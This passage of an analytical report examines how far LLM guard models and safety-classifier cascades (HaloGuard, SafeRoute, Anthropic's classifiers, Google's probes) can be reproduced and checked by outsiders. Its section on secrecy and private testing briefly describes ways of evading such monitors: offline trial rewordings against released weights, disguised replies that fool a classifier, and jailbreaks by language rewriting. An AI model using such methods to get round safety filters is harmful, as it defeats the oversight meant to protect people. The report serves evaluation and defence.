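| HaloGuard | Weights and sample code public; training code not found | None found | Category names and a short example constitution | 0.65 for the small model | Public |

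IBM does not appear to have released its dataset of over 300,000 statements. Nagireddy and colleagues wrote in July 2024 that they planned to release it openly. They still called the pipeline "reproducible" in an abstract published in October 2025, but the conference's page for the paper has no link to the data, and web searches turned up no copy.

Calling the pipeline "reproducible" is fair if that means others can rebuild it. The paper includes the taxonomy, prompt and sampling settings, and both Mixtral and BERT are open models. But Mixtral would generate different statements on a new run, and the published prompt leaves the number of pairs per request blank, so another team would get a somewhat different detector. Without IBM's own detectors, outsiders also can't tell which number in the inconsistent row of the paper's results table is wrong.

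SafeRoute is easier to check. Anyone can recompute the scores of the two Llama Guard models, the entropy rule and the perfect router, because these need only public models and test sets. Outsiders would have to train their own router, but Lee and colleagues give the training settings, including the learning rate, and their five training runs gave similar results. The corrected paper has no link to the code, although the reader who reported the formatting error had presumably seen the code.

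GuardChain's sources are public too, but the published counts don't quite match. Majhi and colleagues report 43,523 texts after removing duplicates. Their random split puts 70% of the texts in the training set, which has 27,641, so the total should be about 39,500. Anyone rebuilding the dataset would need to know what happened to the other 4,000 or so.

HaloGuard is the only system in the table that outsiders can download and run as a finished filter. For the small model, Astroware provides the full system prompt, the threshold and a specific version of the library. The sample code names a different repository from the one it appears in, which may confuse people but is easy to fix.

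Rebuilding HaloGuard would be much harder. The technical report, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), ends by inviting others to "inspect the constitution, rerun the pipeline", but it prints only about 50 short example entries, while the full constitution has 2,940 subcategories. It also contradicts the model's documentation on how Astroware trained the classifier. The report describes full fine-tuning and a separate threshold for each label, while the documentation describes LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and a single threshold for all labels.

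Outsiders can't reproduce the results from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, but they can rebuild parts of the designs. Cunningham and colleagues publish the probe's equations, window length and loss function, so a developer could train a similar probe on an open model. Their training labels came from a private classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4, but they found that the ordinary labels from their synthetic data worked about as well, which makes a rebuild more practical.

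| System | Rerun the numbers | Rebuild the method | Test on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's cascade | No | Yes | Only with a rebuilt copy |
| SafeRoute | Yes, except for the trained router | Yes | With a retrained router |
| GuardChain | No | Mostly | Only with a rebuilt copy |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | No | Partly, on an open model | Only by testing Claude |
| Google's probes | No | Partly, on an open model | Only by testing Gemini |
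| OpenAI's biology monitor | No | Loosely, with gpt-oss-safeguard | Only by testing OpenAI's products |
| HaloGuard | Yes, for the public benchmarks | Loosely | Yes |

No outside team seems to have published a rerun of a complete cascade. Rebuilds of the general ideas are more common. Alfano and colleagues trained an attention probe like Google's for a different model and got similar results. Astroware's models show that training on a constitution can produce a good prompt classifier, although nobody has tested them with months of paid attacks, as Anthropic tested its own. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, a paper from ICML 2026, also builds a cascade that escalates uncertain inputs. These rebuilds don't confirm any particular error rate, but they make it less likely that the designs work only for their inventors.

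### Reruns of single guard models

Independent tests of single guard models are easier to find, and their results are mixed. *DynaGuard* (2025), which introduces a guard model for user-written rules, also reran NVIDIA's guard from the Aegis 2.0 project and reproduced all of its published scores except the F1 on WildGuard.

Results for Llama-Guard-3-1B, the small model in SafeRoute, vary far more. Lee and colleagues found it caught 55% to 86% of the harmful items, depending on the test set. In GuardZoo, where Mo and colleagues relabeled the data, its accuracy and F1 imply it caught only about 16%. Majhi and colleagues reported it caught nothing in their jailbreak tests.

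The test sets differ, but probably not enough to explain such a wide range. One possible cause is the chat template, the fixed format in which a guard model expects its input, with special markers around each message. The wrong markers can make the model judge the wrong text or give an answer that the testing program can't read. SafeRoute's formatting error involved the same model and was still in the paper when it was published at a conference. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), a paper on a guard in commercial use, ran every model with its official template to avoid this problem.

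Testers also have to decide what counts as a flag. Astroware has published two sets of F1 scores for what appears to be the same guard, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. The earlier set comes from the documentation for *Halo4B-guard-alpha*, a previous Astroware model.

| Test set | Earlier documentation | *HaloGuard 1.0* |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 80.6 | 68.3 |
| ToxicChat | 81.9 | 69.5 |
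| Aegis | 72.4 | 90.8 |
| WildGuard | 86.3 | 85.6 |
| Average of all seven sets | 85.8 | 85.6 |

The averages are almost the same, but three scores differ by 12 to 18 points. Astroware doesn't explain the difference. It probably arises because Qwen3Guard has three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. If the tester counts "controversial" as harmful, the guard flags more harmful prompts but also more harmless ones. That raises its score on Aegis, where about two-thirds of the prompts are harmful, and lowers it on ToxicChat, where only 7% are.

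This choice affects the size of HaloGuard's lead on ToxicChat. In Astroware's comparison, the small HaloGuard model scores 7.9 points higher than the best other guard. With Qwen3Guard's earlier score, the lead would be only 1.6 points.

### Random variation

Many comparisons run each guard once. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) is unusually broad, testing 35 guards on 44 datasets, but it too runs each one once and gives no range for the scores. Outsiders can't repeat all of it because the team built three of the 19 test groups from internal data.

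*DynaGuard* shows roughly how much a score can change between runs. The team repeated each test two to six times with different random seeds. On six existing benchmarks, the standard deviation of F1 was between 0.3 and 1.9 points for the WildGuard model and between 5.3 and 11.2 points for Google's ShieldGemma. It was 7.7 points for NVIDIA's guard on the WildGuard benchmark, the one score the team couldn't reproduce. These estimates are rough because they come from so few runs.

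If two guards' scores each have a standard deviation of 1 point across runs, the difference between single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one guard is better. Testers can remove the variation between runs by always taking the most probable token, as Nagireddy and colleagues did with Llama Guard, but the uncertainty from a small test set would remain.

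### Thresholds and speed

If developers choose a threshold on the same data they use to report results, the results look better than they should. Lee and colleagues avoided this by fixing both of SafeRoute's thresholds at 0.5. Astroware calls its threshold of 0.65 "tuned" but doesn't name the data it used, so outsiders can't tell whether its benchmark scores are inflated.

Cunningham and colleagues tried different probe thresholds on their recorded exchanges and report that a probe followed by the Haiku classifier could be more robust than that classifier alone and use a hundredth of the compute. In the shadow deployment, the probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, which works out to about an 18th of the compute. The saving may have been smaller because the production threshold was set more cautiously, but an operator who planned for a hundredfold saving would still need over five times as much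 compute as expected.

Running times are hard to compare because they depend on the processor, the software and the number of texts processed at once. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* states that its timings are comparable only within the same run. In its results, a guard with 0.1 billion parameters takes 40 milliseconds, while a related one with 0.3 billion takes 10.

A cascade's savings depend on how fast its small model runs relative to its large one, and published measurements of that ratio differ. SafeRoute's small model takes about 22% as long as the 8B version in Lee and colleagues' measurements, but 32% as long in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. At an escalation rate of 20%, this difference raises the cascade's predicted running time from 42% to 52% of the large model's, even though the guard models are identical.

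### Hosted models, graders and private attacks

A company can change a hosted guard at any time, while a downloaded copy stays the same. For example, Anthropic has changed how its filters treat the question "What is protein?", so a test using that question would now give a different result. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compares 19 guard systems, five of which are hosted services or depend on a hosted model, including moderation services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Outsiders can rerun the tests on those five only if the companies still offer the same versions.

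Anthropic's attack tests also depend on a language model to grade the answers, and a different grader could count a different number of successful attacks in the same transcripts. In the tests on recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as stopped if the classifier flags the reply at any point, even if useful details have already reached the user. They acknowledge that this may underestimate the attackers' success.

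Outsiders can't check how much either choice matters, because the transcripts and graders are private. Repeating the experiment would require hiring new attackers. Anthropic's own vulnerability counts were too small to rank its systems reliably.

### The case for secrecy

Some of this material is worth keeping private because attackers could use it to test their attempts undetected. Anyone with HaloGuard's weights can try as many rewordings as they like on their own computer until one scores below 0.65, but attempts against Claude all have to go through Anthropic, which may notice and close the account.

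Knowing a monitor's policy probably helps attackers too. The British testers who broke GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards could read the policy, but there was no comparison group without access to it, so it's hard to know how much it helped them.

Cryptographers usually publish their ciphers and keep secret only a short key, which users can replace if it leaks. A classifier has no such key, so if its weights leak, the developer has to train a new classifier, which may well have some of the same weaknesses.

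A successful attack can remain dangerous after one company blocks it, because it may work on other companies' models. Transcripts of attacks on weapons filters can also contain the instructions the filters are supposed to block.

However, these reasons don't explain most of the gaps in the first table. IBM's biased statements are offensive, but similar text is easy to find, and the team had planned to publish them. An attacker would learn very little about any filter in use from GuardChain's exact data split. Astroware has already released its weights, so withholding the constitution can't do much to protect the filter. Astroware may have commercial reasons, since it described the training data for its earlier guard as "proprietary".

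Secrecy only slows attackers down, because they can find a filter's limits by trial and error. Anthropic's automated attacker took only a day or two to beat the best human attempts.

### Ways to check a private system

Companies can give trusted outsiders access without publishing anything sensitive, as Anthropic did with government testers and FAR.AI. This is probably the best available test of a private filter, but its value to everyone else depends on what the company reports. Anthropic's paper mentions the experts' universal jailbreaks only in a footnote. The British findings on GPT-5.6 are more informative because they include how quickly the attacks succeeded and how much the testers could see.

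Developers can also explain a weakness without revealing a working attack. Cunningham and colleagues use a riddle about making hydrochloric acid, an ordinary chemical, to show how a disguised reply can fool a classifier that doesn't see the prompt. Readers can test their own filters for this weakness without learning anything about weapons.

Other projects released only part of their materials. Tan and colleagues published LionGuard 2's weights and some of its training data. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* released nine test sets. Six are based on threats its team found in real traffic, and three on known jailbreak methods, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese. Other developers can use these sets to test their guards on attacks that older benchmarks don't include.

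For the most sensitive tests, a company could publish each detector's scores and the correct labels without the texts. If Anthropic did this for its 7,000 recorded attacks, outsiders could use half of them to choose the weights for combining the probe and the classifier, then test those weights on the other half. They could also measure how often both detectors miss the same attack. They couldn't check whether the labels were right, but the scores alone would be of little use to an attacker.
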